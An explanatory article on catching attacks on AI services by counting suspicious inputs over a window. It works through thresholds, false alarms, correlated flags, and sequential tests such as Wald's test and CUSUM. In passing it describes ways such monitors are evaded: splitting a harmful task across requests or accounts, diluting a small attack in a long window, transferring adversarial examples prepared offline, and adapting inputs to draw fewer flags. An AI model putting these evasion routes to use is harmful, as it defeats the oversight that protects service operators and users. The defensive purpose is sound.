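# Detecting an adversarial attack by counting suspicious inputs: thresholds, false alarms and missed attacks

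## What an attack alarm counts, and the two ways it can be wrong

Companies that offer AI models over the internet look for misuse in the inputs customers send, such as prompts to a language model or pictures to an image classifier. Some attacks take hundreds or thousands of inputs, and one way to catch them is to count suspicious inputs. A *per-input detector*, which may be another model or a simple rule, classifies each input as suspicious or not, and each suspicious result is a *flag*. The service adds up the flags over a *window*, which the operator sets as a number of inputs (the last 1,000) or a period of time (the last seven days). When the total reaches the *alarm threshold*, the service raises an *alarm*, which is its decision that an attack is under way.

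*Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for software developers, describes a system of this general kind, which sorts requests to the GPT-5 model by risk. A customer organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. The customer may well be a company whose app users together send thousands of requests an hour, and OpenAI tells developers to expect that some of those users will eventually try something that violates its policies.

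### Why one flag is weak evidence

The reason for waiting is that false flags can far outnumber correct ones. *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting attacks against image classifiers, gives a short version of the calculation. A detector with a *false positive rate* of 5%, meaning that it flags 5% of harmless inputs, will produce about 50 false flags in a window of 1,000 inputs. If the *attack share*, the fraction of inputs that belong to the attack, is 1%, the window contains only 10 attack inputs, and at 0.1% it contains one. Even if the detector caught all ten, it would produce about five times as many false flags as correct ones. At 5,000 inputs an hour, it would produce about 250 flags every hour with no attacker present.

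The general formula needs one more quantity, the *hit rate*, which is the share of attack inputs that the detector flags. Write π for the attack share, h for the hit rate and f for the false positive rate. The share of flags that fall on real attack inputs, or precision, is then

precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f).

When π is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect on AI agents, which are language models that operate tools such as mail and payment services. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads. Given one hijacked and one unhijacked session at random, one of their detectors ranked the hijacked session as more suspicious about 88% of the time, a good score by the usual measure. But with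 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 0.076, or 12.2 false flags for every true one. The problem is barely noticeable in the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, because attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The paper imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each touching about ten records. Every flag goes to a single security officer. For most flags to be genuine, the false positive rate has to be around 1 in 100,000. At that rate, two thirds of flags are genuine if the hit rate is perfect, and 58% are genuine if it is 70%, so the false positive rate matters far more than the hit rate. Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to react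 if there were 100 false reports a day and only two real ones.

Detectors have not come close to that figure. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors still had a false positive rate of roughly 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000. The benefit of a better detector can also be lost if attacks get rarer. In a worked example from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a defence that stops 90% of attacks and wrongly triggers on 1% of harmless interactions has a precision of 47.6% when 1% of interactions are attacks. If attacks become ten times rarer, the defence needs a false positive rate ten times lower to keep about the same precision.

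An operator who acts on every flag therefore punishes mostly harmless users, but ignoring the flags makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses this dilemma by proposing waiting-time policies as a compromise, and counting flags over a window is another.

### Is this input malicious, or is an attack under way?

Counting works because detecting that an attack is in progress over a sequence of queries is a different goal from deciding whether any one query is malicious. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) made this distinction in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* and called for *stateful detection*, which keeps a record of past inputs instead of judging each one alone.

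The table shows how the two questions can have different answers. It gives the average number of flags in a window of 1,000 inputs for two detectors, each with a hit rate of 80%. The percentage in brackets is the share of those flags that fall on attack inputs.

| Attack inputs in the window | Flags at a 5% false positive rate | Flags at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 (0%) | 10 (0%) |
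| 1 | 51 (2%) | 11 (7%) |
| 10 | 58 (14%) | 18 (45%) |
| 50 | 88 (46%) | 50 (81%) |

With 50 attack inputs, the weaker detector's count rises from 50 flags to 88. If inputs are independent of one another, a clean window would almost never reach 88 by chance, so an operator could tell that an attack was under way. But more than half of the flags still fall on harmless inputs, so blocking every flagged input would block more harmless inputs than attack inputs. With 10 attack inputs, the weaker detector is inadequate for both detecting the attack and choosing which inputs to block, because the count rises only to 58, which a clean window often reaches by chance.

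*Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference* (Jin and Ke, 2014) shows how wide this gap can be. It considers p measurements, nearly all of them pure noise with mean 0 and variance 1. A fraction p^(−ϑ) of them carries a signal that raises the mean by √(2r log p), so a larger ϑ makes signals rarer and a larger r makes them stronger. For very large p, when r is below ϑ, no method of picking out the signals makes appreciably fewer mistakes than calling every measurement noise. Much weaker signals are enough to detect that some are present. For ϑ between 1/2 and 3/4, r only has to exceed ϑ − 1/2. At ϑ = 0.6, which in a window of 1,000 would mean about 16 attack inputs, detection becomes possible at r = 0.1, but picking out most of the signals becomes possible only at r = 0.6. A window that small follows the theory only roughly, but there is still a large region where one can detect an attack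 without identifying the attack inputs.

All this assumes that the operator knows what harmless traffic looks like. If a security course starts and its students all ask about malware, the count rises with no attacker present. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their own test. It checks whether a batch of images differs from clean ones, and a batch can differ for innocent reasons.

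An alarm does not identify the attack inputs, so it suits responses aimed at an account or a stream of traffic. Zhou and colleagues suggest slowing the source down, switching on more resource-intensive defences or sending the traffic to a human. OpenAI may hold back an answer while it runs further checks, and it blocks the individual user when it is highly confident of a violation. In Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, which covers the OpenAI models Microsoft hosts, a suspicious pattern triggers a second review, usually automated and sometimes human. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who normally has a chance to explain or fix the problem before any suspension.

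### False alarms and missed attacks

An alarm can be wrong by sounding when there is no attack, which is a *false alarm*, or by not sounding before an attack ends or succeeds, which is a *missed attack*. An alarm that sounds an hour after the attacker has finished therefore counts as a miss. The *false alarm rate* is how often the alarm sounds when there is no attack, per window or per unit of time. For missed attacks, statisticians usually report the *test power*, the probability that a test raises the alarm when there is an attack.

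The false alarm rate differs from the false positive rate, though security papers often use the two names for one thing. Changing the alarm threshold changes the false alarm rate but leaves the detector's 5% false positive rate the same. With the threshold at 50 flags per 1,000 inputs, about half of all clean windows set off the alarm. With the threshold at 100, practically none do, by a binomial calculation, but the alarm also misses about nineteen in twenty attacks of 50 inputs.

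The number of false alarms a day also depends on how many windows the service fills. At a false alarm rate of 1% per window, a service that fills five windows an hour would have a little over one false alarm a day, and one that keeps a daily window for each of 10,000 customers would have a hundred. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) warns that comparisons between detectors are misleading unless they use the same unit of counting. In Axelsson's example, a rate of 1 in 100,000 gives one false report a day if the unit is a group of ten log records, and ten if it is a single record.

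A daily limit on false positives can reverse the ranking of detection methods. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares several ways of finding attacks in computer logs. Signatures, which are fixed patterns that match known attacks, found 73% of the cases but produced 4,640 false positives a day. Under a limit of 10 false positives a day, signatures found none, while a method that combines weak signals and gives more weight to rare ones found 49%.

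False alarms affect real customers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Cybersecurity checks* that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Customers who wrongly lose access can contact support before the seven-day restriction ends. Customers can also appeal account warnings.

### Four design choices

Anyone who builds an attack alarm has to decide which inputs to flag, whose inputs to count together, how long the counting window should be and where to set the threshold.

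A detector may flag harmful content, an unusual pattern of use, or, in the system of Chen and colleagues, an image that closely resembles earlier ones from the same user. In *Should I Raise the Red Flag?*, Zohrevand and Glässer (2019) caution that unusual behavior is not necessarily malicious, and that looking for it can overwhelm operators with false positives. Some systems also weigh the flags, as Microsoft does by scoring both the frequency and the severity of harmful content. The detector's hit rate on attack inputs must be higher than its false positive rate on harmless ones. Otherwise, the number of flags can't help reveal an attack, however long the window.

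Customers partly decide whose inputs are counted together. OpenAI lets a developer attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a code that stands for one end user. If suspicious activity exceeds the threshold, OpenAI can then restrict only that user, whereas without the identifier the whole organisation can lose access. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends the identifiers but does not require them. A service can also count flags from several accounts together, which is called *pooling*. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, note that splitting one attack across several histories can let it pass, while merging the requests of unrelated people can make harmless use look like an attack.

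A longer window includes more of the inputs from a slow attack, but it also includes more false flags and requires the service to store people's inputs for longer. Chen and colleagues let the window's length depend on the operator's resources and list privacy among the drawbacks of storing inputs.

The choice of threshold trades the two errors against each other most directly. Zohrevand and Glässer observe that a slightly mistuned threshold can cause a huge number of false alarms or routinely let attacks through. OpenAI gives no figure for its thresholds in either of its two guides to these checks, and it describes the cybersecurity system as still being calibrated.

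### Attacks that need many inputs, and attacks that do not

Counting can work only against attacks that produce suspicious inputs to count. One example is a *query-based attack*, in which the attacker sends a model many queries and uses its answers to guide the next change to the input. The goal is to find an *adversarial example*, an input altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. The queries tend to resemble one another closely, and Chen and colleagues built their detector to look for that resemblance.

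A *decomposition attack* splits a harmful task into requests that each look harmless, and the attacker then combines the answers. Sun and colleagues point out that ordinary users make the same requests, so judging single requests better cannot distinguish attackers from ordinary users. Flagging harmful content is therefore of little use, and the service has to track what a set of answers provides in combination. *Magnet* (2026) takes this approach across separate sessions, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) treats harm spread over many requests separately from harm that a single prompt reveals.

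Copying a model from its answers also takes many queries, because the copier trains another model on a large number of responses. This technique, called distillation, is widely used for legitimate purposes too. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks innocent on its own, but Anthropic recognized the attack when tens of thousands of variations on such prompts arrived through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

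Other attacks produce no series of suspicious inputs to count. An attacker can train a substitute model, prepare an adversarial example against it offline, and send the finished input to the real service once. Such examples often work on the service's model too. Chen and colleagues say that monitoring queries cannot detect them, and propose pairing their detector with a classifier trained to resist transferred examples. Counting also misses a harmful request that the model answers the first time someone asks, and anything an attacker does with a copy of the model on their own computers, where the company that made it receives no inputs.

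## Choosing the alarm threshold for a fixed number of inputs

The simplest attack alarm counts the flagged inputs in a window of fixed size, checks the total only when the window is full, and then starts again from zero. For example, a detector might have a false positive rate of 1%, a hit rate of 80%, and a window of 1,000 inputs. How many flags should trigger the alarm?

### The count with and without an attack

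Write n for the number of inputs in the window, X for the number of flags and c for the alarm threshold, so that the alarm sounds when X is at least c. As before, f is the false positive rate, h the hit rate and π the attack share. If there is no attack, and each input draws a flag with probability f independently of the others, X follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin:

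P(X = x) = C(n, x) f^x (1 − f)^(n − x),

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to pick x inputs out of n. The average count is nf, and the standard deviation, which measures how far counts typically stray from the average, is √(nf(1 − f)). In the example these come to 10 flags and 3.1 flags. About three quarters of clean windows contain between 7 and 13.

During an attack, an input picked at random from the window draws a flag with probability

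p = (1 − π)f + πh = f + π(h − f).

The average count therefore rises by nπ(h − f). Replacing a harmless input with an attack input adds 0.79 flags on average, so ten attack inputs raise the average count from 10 to 17.9.

An attack lowers the count if its inputs draw fewer flags than ordinary ones. An attacker who controls physical sensors can do this by keeping their readings unusually close to the expected values. Bonczek and Bezzo (2021), in *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, also model the number of flags as binomial, but they compare the observed rate with bounds above and below the expected rate. For an AI service, usually only a count that is too high is a concern.

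### The smallest threshold that keeps false alarms rare

The standard way to balance false alarms against missed attacks is to cap the false alarm rate at some level α and then make missed attacks as rare as possible. UW-Madison's *Stat 710, Lecture 14* (2019) describes this approach for statistical tests in general, and Smirnov (2024) uses it for attack detection in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Random Samples*. In *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, Anand and Pappas (2026) choose the threshold for a forecasting system's attack detector based on the false alarm rate its operator can accept.

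For a counter, this means choosing the smallest whole number c for which P(X ≥ c) is no more than α when there is no attack, since a higher threshold would miss more attacks. In the example, with α at 0.1%, c is 22. A clean window reaches 22 flags with probability 0.065%, but it reaches 21 with probability 0.15%, which exceeds α. Because flags come in whole numbers, the operator can't set the false alarm rate to exactly 0.1%.

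The table gives the exact binomial results for three thresholds, when the window contains exactly 10, 20 or 30 attack inputs.

| Alarm threshold | False alarm rate per window | Detection at 1% attack share | Detection at 2% | Detection at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.69% | 41% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 22 | 0.065% | 14% | 89% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 0.0042% | 3% | 63% | 99% |

At a threshold of 22, an attack of 10 inputs will probably go undetected, since the average count is 17.9, while an attack of 20 will probably be detected, since the average count is 25.8. If each input instead had an independent 1%, 2% or 3% chance of belonging to the attack, the number of attack inputs would vary from window to window, and the detection rates at a threshold of 22 would be about 19%, 80% and 99%.

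Some systems use a cruder rule. *FDINet* (2023), a defence against model copying, takes a majority vote over a batch of queries, and its accuracy improved as the batches grew. But in a window of 1,000 inputs, a majority is more than 500 flags, and the example detector's average count reaches 500 only when 62% of the inputs belong to the attack. A majority vote therefore suits a batch from one suspected client much better than a stream in which attack inputs are rare.

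### From one window to false alarms per day

If a service fills M windows a day, the expected number of false alarms per day is Mα, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − α)^M when the windows are independent. At a threshold of 22, a service with 120 windows a day would average one false alarm about every 13 days, and a service with 10,000 would average 6.5 a day.

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives an example of this from mass surveillance. A system checks each person against 1,000 indicators and reports anyone who matches at least 15. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each indicator, and so matches five on average. The probability of matching 15 particular indicators by chance is about 3 in 10^35, but the probability of matching at least 15 of the 1,000 is 0.0226%, so a city of a million innocent people produces about 226 false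 reports.

It is easier to start from a tolerable number of false alarms and work back to the threshold. *Image Anomalies* (2018), a review of methods for finding unusual regions in pictures, recommends setting that number for the whole image and dividing it by the number of tests. An operator who can tolerate one false alarm a day across 10,000 windows needs a rate of 0.01% per window. A threshold of 24 gives slightly too many, at 1.09 false alarms a day, and 25 gives 0.42. Raising the threshold to 25 also reduces detection of a 20-input attack from 89% to 63%.

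Bridges, Jamieson and Reed (2017), in *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors*, tested the same arithmetic on computer network records. Their system had about 2,500 detectors, which scored 1.57 million events in 337 minutes of simulated traffic. Two conventional cut-offs, which report the most unusual 2% or 0.3% of events, produced about 50 and 14 alerts a minute. The researchers then assumed that staff could handle one alert a minute, divided this by the number of events per minute and got a cut-off of 0.02%. With that cut-off, the system produced 0.64 alerts a minute.

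### Changing the detector or the window

An operator can change other settings besides the threshold. Each row below shows the example with one thing changed. It gives the smallest threshold that keeps false alarms under 0.1% per window, and the chance of detecting an attack that makes up 1% of inputs at that threshold.

| Change | Alarm threshold | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22 | 14% |
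| Hit rate raised to 100% | 22 | 29% |
| False positive rate halved to 0.5% | 14 | 40% |
| False positive rate doubled to 2% | 36 | 5% |
| Window lengthened to 5,000 inputs | 74 | over 98% |

One ratio explains most of this. Dividing the rise in the average count by the standard deviation of a clean count gives

π(h − f)√n / √(f(1 − f)).

In the example, this is 2.5 for an attack share of 1%. A perfect hit rate raises it by only a quarter, because h − f cannot exceed 0.99. Halving the false positive rate raises it by about 40% and also lowers the threshold, which a perfect hit rate does not do. This agrees with Axelsson's finding for single flags that the false positive rate matters more than the hit rate.

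The ratio grows with the square root of the window length, so a window four times as long doubles the ratio, provided that the attack share stays the same. But if the attacker sends only ten inputs in total, a window of 5,000 dilutes them, and the chance of detection falls from 14% to about 2%. The best window is roughly as long as the attack, but the operator does not know the attack's length in advance.

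### When counting flags is the best possible test

Under certain conditions, no other rule based on the same flags can outperform a threshold on their number. The proof uses a result from *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), by Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson. The result applies to tests that decide between two fully specified explanations of some data. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the data under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. Among all tests with the same false alarm rate, the one that sounds the alarm when this ratio is large enough has the highest test power.

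Suppose that each input draws a flag independently, with probability f if there is no attack and p if there is one. Each flag then multiplies the likelihood ratio by p/f, and each unflagged input multiplies it by (1 − p)/(1 − f). For a window with x flags, the ratio is

L(x) = (p/f)^x × ((1 − p)/(1 − f))^(n − x).

The ratio doesn't depend on the order of the flags, and since p is larger than f, more flags always mean a larger ratio. A threshold on the ratio is therefore equivalent to a threshold on the count. Evans (2026) works through this case in *Theory of Statistical Inference* and also concludes that the same counter is the best test against every attack share, because the threshold depends only on f and the chosen false alarm rate, so an operator doesn't have to guess how big the attack will be.

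The argument fails if the inputs differ in ways the operator knows about. For example, if some customers' harmless inputs are flagged more often than others', a flag on one of those customers' inputs should count for less. The argument also fails if the order of the inputs carries information, as when attack inputs come in a burst.

A third problem is that an attacker may adapt to the data. In Smirnov's model, an adversary sees a whole sample of random numbers, then chooses which ones to raise or lower by a fixed amount. If the adversary can leave slightly more than a certain share untouched, the altered sample can look so much like a clean one that any test's false alarm rate and missed attack rate add up to nearly 1, which makes the test almost useless. An attacker on an AI service is weaker because they have no access to other customers' inputs. Still, the optimality result covers a fixed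 attack, and real attackers can change their inputs to draw fewer flags.

The result also takes the flags as given. Most detectors compute a score and flag the inputs above a cut-off, so an input just above the cut-off counts the same as one far above it. Suppose that the example detector also has a stricter cut-off, which only 0.1% of harmless inputs exceed but 50% of attack inputs do. An operator who counted only these strong flags could set the alarm threshold at 6 and still keep the chance of a false alarm under 0.1% per window. The chance of detecting an attack of ten inputs would rise from 14% to about 60%.

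The best test would use both kinds of flag and add up the logarithm of each input's likelihood ratio. For an attack share of 1%, a strong flag would get about six times the weight of a weak one. But the operator can only work out these weights by knowing how attack inputs score, and a new kind of attack may score differently. A plain count requires less knowledge of the attack but is somewhat less powerful.

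### What the errors cost and how likely an attack is

Nothing so far says why the false alarm rate should be 0.1% instead of 1%. That depends on how often attacks happen and how much harm each error does. Let q be the probability, before anyone looks at the flags, that a window contains an attack. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed attack. After seeing x flags, the operator should sound the alarm if the expected cost of staying silent is greater, which means that the odds of an attack have to exceed F/M. As Pollanen notes in the surveillance setting, those odds are the likelihood ratio multiplied by the prior odds, q/(1 − q). The rule is therefore to sound the alarm when

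L(x) > (F/M) × (1 − q)/q.

Suppose that one window in 10,000 contains an attack, that each input in such a window has a 2% chance of being part of the attack, and that a missed attack is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio then has to exceed 100 to justify an alarm. It is about 64 at 21 flags and 167 at 22, so the best threshold is again 22. If attacks were ten times as common, the threshold would fall to 20. If attacks stayed at one window in 10,000 but a miss were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would rise to 24.

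A tenfold change in either the costs or the prior moves the threshold by about 2.4 flags, so rough estimates are enough to choose an approximate threshold. But being off by two or three flags noticeably changes the rates of both false alarms and missed attacks.

With these numbers and a threshold of 22, only about one alarm in nine would be genuine. Alarms therefore have the same base-rate problem as single flags, though in a much milder form. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) treats the share of alarms that are false as often the more relevant measure for a busy system, because tightening every test also suppresses real detections. Eight false alarms for each real one may be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second automated check, but that rate is hard to defend if an alarm suspends a customer.

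### Harmless flags come in clusters

The calculations above assume that flags on harmless inputs are independent, and in real traffic they probably aren't. A person who asks one question about pesticides is likely to ask several more, and a detector that wrongly flags the first may well flag the rest. A news event can also cause correlated false flags across thousands of users.

Clustering leaves the average count alone but spreads the counts out. If every pair of inputs in a clean window has the same correlation ρ between their flags, the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, becomes

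nf(1 − f) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

A correlation of only 0.01 between the flags on any two inputs multiplies the variance of the flag count by 11 in a window of 1,000 inputs. When one input is flagged, the chance that any other given input is also flagged rises from 1% to about 2%, but the window contains almost half a million pairs, and their correlations add up. The standard deviation rises from 3.1 flags to 10.4.

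Calculating the false alarm rate requires a full distribution of the flag count with this extra spread. The usual choice is the beta-binomial, in which each window has its own flag rate, drawn at random from a beta distribution, and inputs are flagged independently at that rate. With an average flag rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.01, many windows have a rate close to zero, while about one in twenty has a rate above 3%. One can think of these high-rate windows as times when a sensitive but harmless topic was popular.

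Under this model, a clean window reaches 22 flags with probability 12.3%, compared with 0.065% in the binomial calculation. The service with 10,000 daily windows would have about 1,200 false alarms a day instead of 6.5. Even a correlation of 0.001 raises the rate to 1.4%. At a correlation of 0.01, the operator has to raise the threshold to 72 to bring the rate back under 0.1%. An attack of 30 inputs would then trigger the alarm only about 1% of the time, whereas the original threshold was almost certain to catch it.

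When flags are correlated, a longer window doesn't solve the problem either. The rise in the count that an attack causes grows in proportion to the window length. The standard deviation grows only with the square root of the length if flags are independent, but with a constant correlation it eventually grows in proportion to the length too. At ρ = 0.01, an attack share of 1% raises the average count by at most 0.8 standard deviations, however long the window is. In practice, correlation may weaken between inputs far apart in time, so long windows could do somewhat better.

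The value of 0.01 is an illustration, and the right figure for a particular service has to come from its own traffic. Other fields have found that the problem is real:

- Disease surveillance compares case counts across places to find outbreaks. *Accounting for spatial correlation in the scan statistic* (2007) simulated such counts with extra variation and correlation between neighbouring counties. A standard test with a nominal false alarm rate of 1% sounded false alarms in up to 80% of simulations.
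- *Monitoring Count Time Series in R* (2014), a guide to outbreak-detection software, models the share of patients who go to hospital with a beta-binomial, because simpler binomial models cope badly with the extra variation.
- Pollanen counted how many of 15 ordinary characteristics, such as long working hours or a degree, each of 30,162 people in a census dataset had. About 5.9% had six or more, against 3.7% under a model without clustering. The gap was not uniform, and at eight or more the model slightly overestimated the share.

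The census effect is far smaller than the effect in the beta-binomial example, partly because 15 characteristics form many fewer pairs than 1,000 inputs do. Its small size is not evidence that clustering in AI traffic is mild.

Some clustering comes from lasting differences between customers. Pollanen compares two neighbourhoods of equal size, one with four times the surveillance exposure of the other, and finds about 23 times as many false reports in the more exposed one. Similarly, a security firm whose legitimate prompts are flagged 2% of the time would set off the alarm far too often. At a threshold of 22, it would do so in about 36% of its clean windows, more than 500 times as often as a customer with the usual 1% flag rate.

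Giving the firm its own threshold of 36 would bring its false alarm rate back under 0.1%. But the alarm would then catch an attack of ten inputs from that account only 5% of the time, which makes the account more attractive to an attacker. Pollanen objects that separate thresholds merely write the unequal exposure into the rules. For an AI service, the better remedy is a detector that makes fewer mistakes on legitimate security work, which lowers the firm's false alarm rate without raising its threshold.

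### Calibrating on recorded harmless traffic

An operator can avoid guessing the correlation by measuring the counts directly. The operator divides recorded traffic believed to be harmless into windows, just as the live system would, counts the flags in each window, and sets the threshold so that only the desired share of windows reaches it. These counts already include the effect of any clustering within the windows.

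Designers of per-input detectors have long set cut-offs in a similar way. *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a method for detecting adversarial examples, chose a cut-off that no more than 5% of legitimate images exceeded. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) does the same for models that handle both images and text, with a target false-alarm rate such as 2%. It uses this approach because nobody knows in advance what the attack inputs will look like.

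*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) estimates a threshold from harmless queries and ten sequences of 300 queries from one known attack. Attack data lets a designer measure how often a given threshold detects that attack. The detection rate may not hold for a different attack, whereas a threshold set from harmless data alone at least controls false alarms whatever the attack is.

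Setting a threshold that rarely causes false alarms takes a lot of clean data. Suppose an operator records 999 clean windows of 1,000 inputs each and sounds the alarm only when a new window has more flags than any of them. If the new window is clean and comes from the same kind of traffic, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1 in 1,000. This calibration requires 999,000 harmless inputs, yet the threshold depends on the single most unusual window. There is about a 5% chance that the true false alarm rate is above 0.3%.

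Another method is to estimate the correlation from the variance of the recorded counts and fit a beta-binomial distribution. This needs fewer windows, but it relies on the beta-binomial being accurate for extreme counts, which matter most for the threshold and for which the data provide the least evidence.

The threshold also depends on whether the recorded traffic was really harmless. Undetected attacks in it push the threshold up, and removing everything that looks odd pushes it down too far. Bridges and colleagues found what looks like the second error in a detector that gave a single score to each 30-second interval of traffic from a real office network. Its designers had fitted a bell curve after setting aside the most unusual 15% of their data. At a cut-off that should have produced 2 alerts in 200 intervals, Bridges and colleagues counted more than 60. They concluded that extreme traffic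 was far more common than the bell curve implied, which they found unsurprising given the discarded data.

Even a well-chosen threshold goes out of date. If a new group of customers or a change to the detector raises the rate of harmless flags from 1% to 1.5%, the false alarm rate at a threshold of 22 rises from 0.065% to about 5%, even with independent flags. On a service that fills 120 windows a day, false alarms would go from one a fortnight to about six a day, so comparing the number of alarms with the number expected, as Bridges and colleagues recommend, will reveal a shift of this size within days. The operator can't tell from this comparison whether the cause is a change in harmless traffic or a real attack, so someone still has to look at the inputs before recalibrating.

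## Alarms that are updated after every input

If the operator checks the count only once every 1,000 inputs, an attack can continue for hundreds of inputs after the evidence is clear. The operator could check after every input instead, but a threshold chosen for a single check would then produce too many false alarms.

### How repeated checks add up

Checking the count after every input adds no false alarms within one fixed window. The count can only rise, so a window that reaches 22 flags by its 600th input would also have at least 22 at the end. False alarms become more frequent if the operator instead checks after every input whether the last 1,000 contain at least 22 flags. With a false positive rate of 1%, harmless traffic would then cause a false alarm about once every 220,000 inputs, by a standard approximation, compared with about once every 1.5 million for separate windows.

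Retesting a growing total causes the same problem. Suppose the operator counts every flag since an account opened and tests the total after each input, with a false alarm rate of at most 0.1% per test. The alarm would sound if there were two flags among the first five inputs, three among the first 19, or 22 among the first 1,000. Each of these events is rare in harmless traffic, but a new customer could set off the alarm at any of these points or at many others in between, so the overall chance of a false alarm is higher than in a single test.

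*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated this mistake in a study comparing two groups of pupils who did not really differ. The test had a nominal false positive probability of 5%, but when it was applied 100 times as each group grew from 10 to 1,000 pupils, it found a difference in 37.6% of simulations. If the data never run out and testing continues, the probability of a false positive can reach 100% (*Always Valid Inference*, 2015).

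### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald developed a test in the 1940s that allows for continual checking from the start. It uses the same likelihood ratio as the fixed-window test, but updates it after every input. The logarithm of the ratio is a running score, which starts at zero and changes by

- ln(p/f) for each flag,
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) for each unflagged input,

where f is the flag rate without an attack and p the flag rate during one. Take f = 1% and p = 5%, which for a detector with an 80% hit rate means that about one input in twenty belongs to the attack. Each flag then adds ln 5 = 1.61 to the score, and each unflagged input subtracts 0.041.

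Suppose that the alarm sounds when the score reaches ln(1000) = 6.91, the point at which the data are 1,000 times as probable under an attack as without one. Four flags in a row bring the score to 6.44 and a fifth sets off the alarm. Flags in a real attack are more spread out. At a flag rate of 5%, the score rises on average by

0.05 × 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.041 = 0.0413

per input, so it takes about 6.91/0.0413 = 167 inputs to reach the threshold. The true average is closer to 180, because the last flag usually carries the score some way past 6.91.

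Wald's test also has a lower threshold, at which it stops and concludes that there is no attack. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) gives simple thresholds that keep the false alarm probability below α and the probability of a missed attack below β. The test stops when the likelihood ratio rises to 1/α or falls to β. With α = 0.1% and β = 5%, the lower threshold on the score is −3.0, which the score would reach after 73 unflagged inputs in a row. The test then takes about 120 inputs on average if there is no attack and about 170 if there is one. A fixed window with the same two error limits needs 336 inputs.

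Wald's test needs fewer observations on average because it can stop early in easy cases. In a coin example from *Hypothesis testing with e-values*, a test with a fixed sample size needs 280 tosses to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time, with both error rates at 5%. Wald's test needs an average of about 138 tosses if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. If the coin actually lands heads 55% of the time, halfway between the two hypotheses, the average rises to 235, and both methods detect the bias only about half the time. Wald proved that no test with error rates as low can have a smaller average sample size under either hypothesis.

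### CUSUM, for an attack that starts at an unknown moment

Wald's test is designed to detect a stream that is hostile from its first input, but an attacker may take over an account after months of ordinary use. Removing the lower threshold and continuing to update the score would detect such an attack slowly, because the score falls by about 0.025 per input in harmless traffic. After 10,000 harmless inputs it would be about −247, and an attack that started then, with a flag rate of 5%, would need about 6,000 inputs to raise it to the alarm threshold.

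E. S. Page's CUSUM test, short for "cumulative sum" and published in 1954, prevents this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + change from this input).

The alarm sounds when the score reaches a threshold b. Flooring the score at zero is equivalent to measuring how far the unfloored score has risen above its lowest point so far. The time of that lowest point is the best guess at when the attack began, so the test can be run without knowing the starting time.

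*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off with random numbers whose mean shifts at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected the shift sooner but caused a false alarm at observation 112.

CUSUM will eventually sound a false alarm if it runs for long enough, so a limit on the probability of ever having one would be of no use. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) notes that statisticians use the average time to a false alarm instead. The other side of the trade-off is the *detection delay*, the number of inputs between the start of an attack and the alarm. For CUSUM the two are related as follows:

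- the average time to a false alarm is at least e^b inputs;
- the average detection delay is roughly b/D inputs.

Here D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average rise in the score per input during the attack. It is 0.0413 in the example. Raising b by a fixed amount multiplies the time between false alarms but only adds to the delay.

| Threshold b | Guaranteed average inputs to a false alarm | Calculated average | Average delay at a 5% flag rate |
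|---|---|---|---|
| 6.91 | 1,000 | about 70,000 | about 160 |
| 9.21 | 10,000 | about 700,000 | about 215 |
| 11.51 | 100,000 | about 7 million | about 270 |

The calculated averages are for independent flags and an attack that begins when the score is zero. They show that the guarantee is very conservative here. An operator who set the threshold from e^b alone would wait a little longer than necessary for each alarm.

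A fixed window with a threshold of 22 gives about one false alarm per 1.5 million inputs. CUSUM has about the same false alarm rate at a threshold of about 10, and takes about 235 inputs on average to detect an attack. The fixed window would take about 440 on average if it sounded the alarm at the 22nd flag, and roughly 800 if the operator waited for the window to fill. This comparison somewhat favours CUSUM because it assumes the operator has guessed the attack's flag rate correctly.

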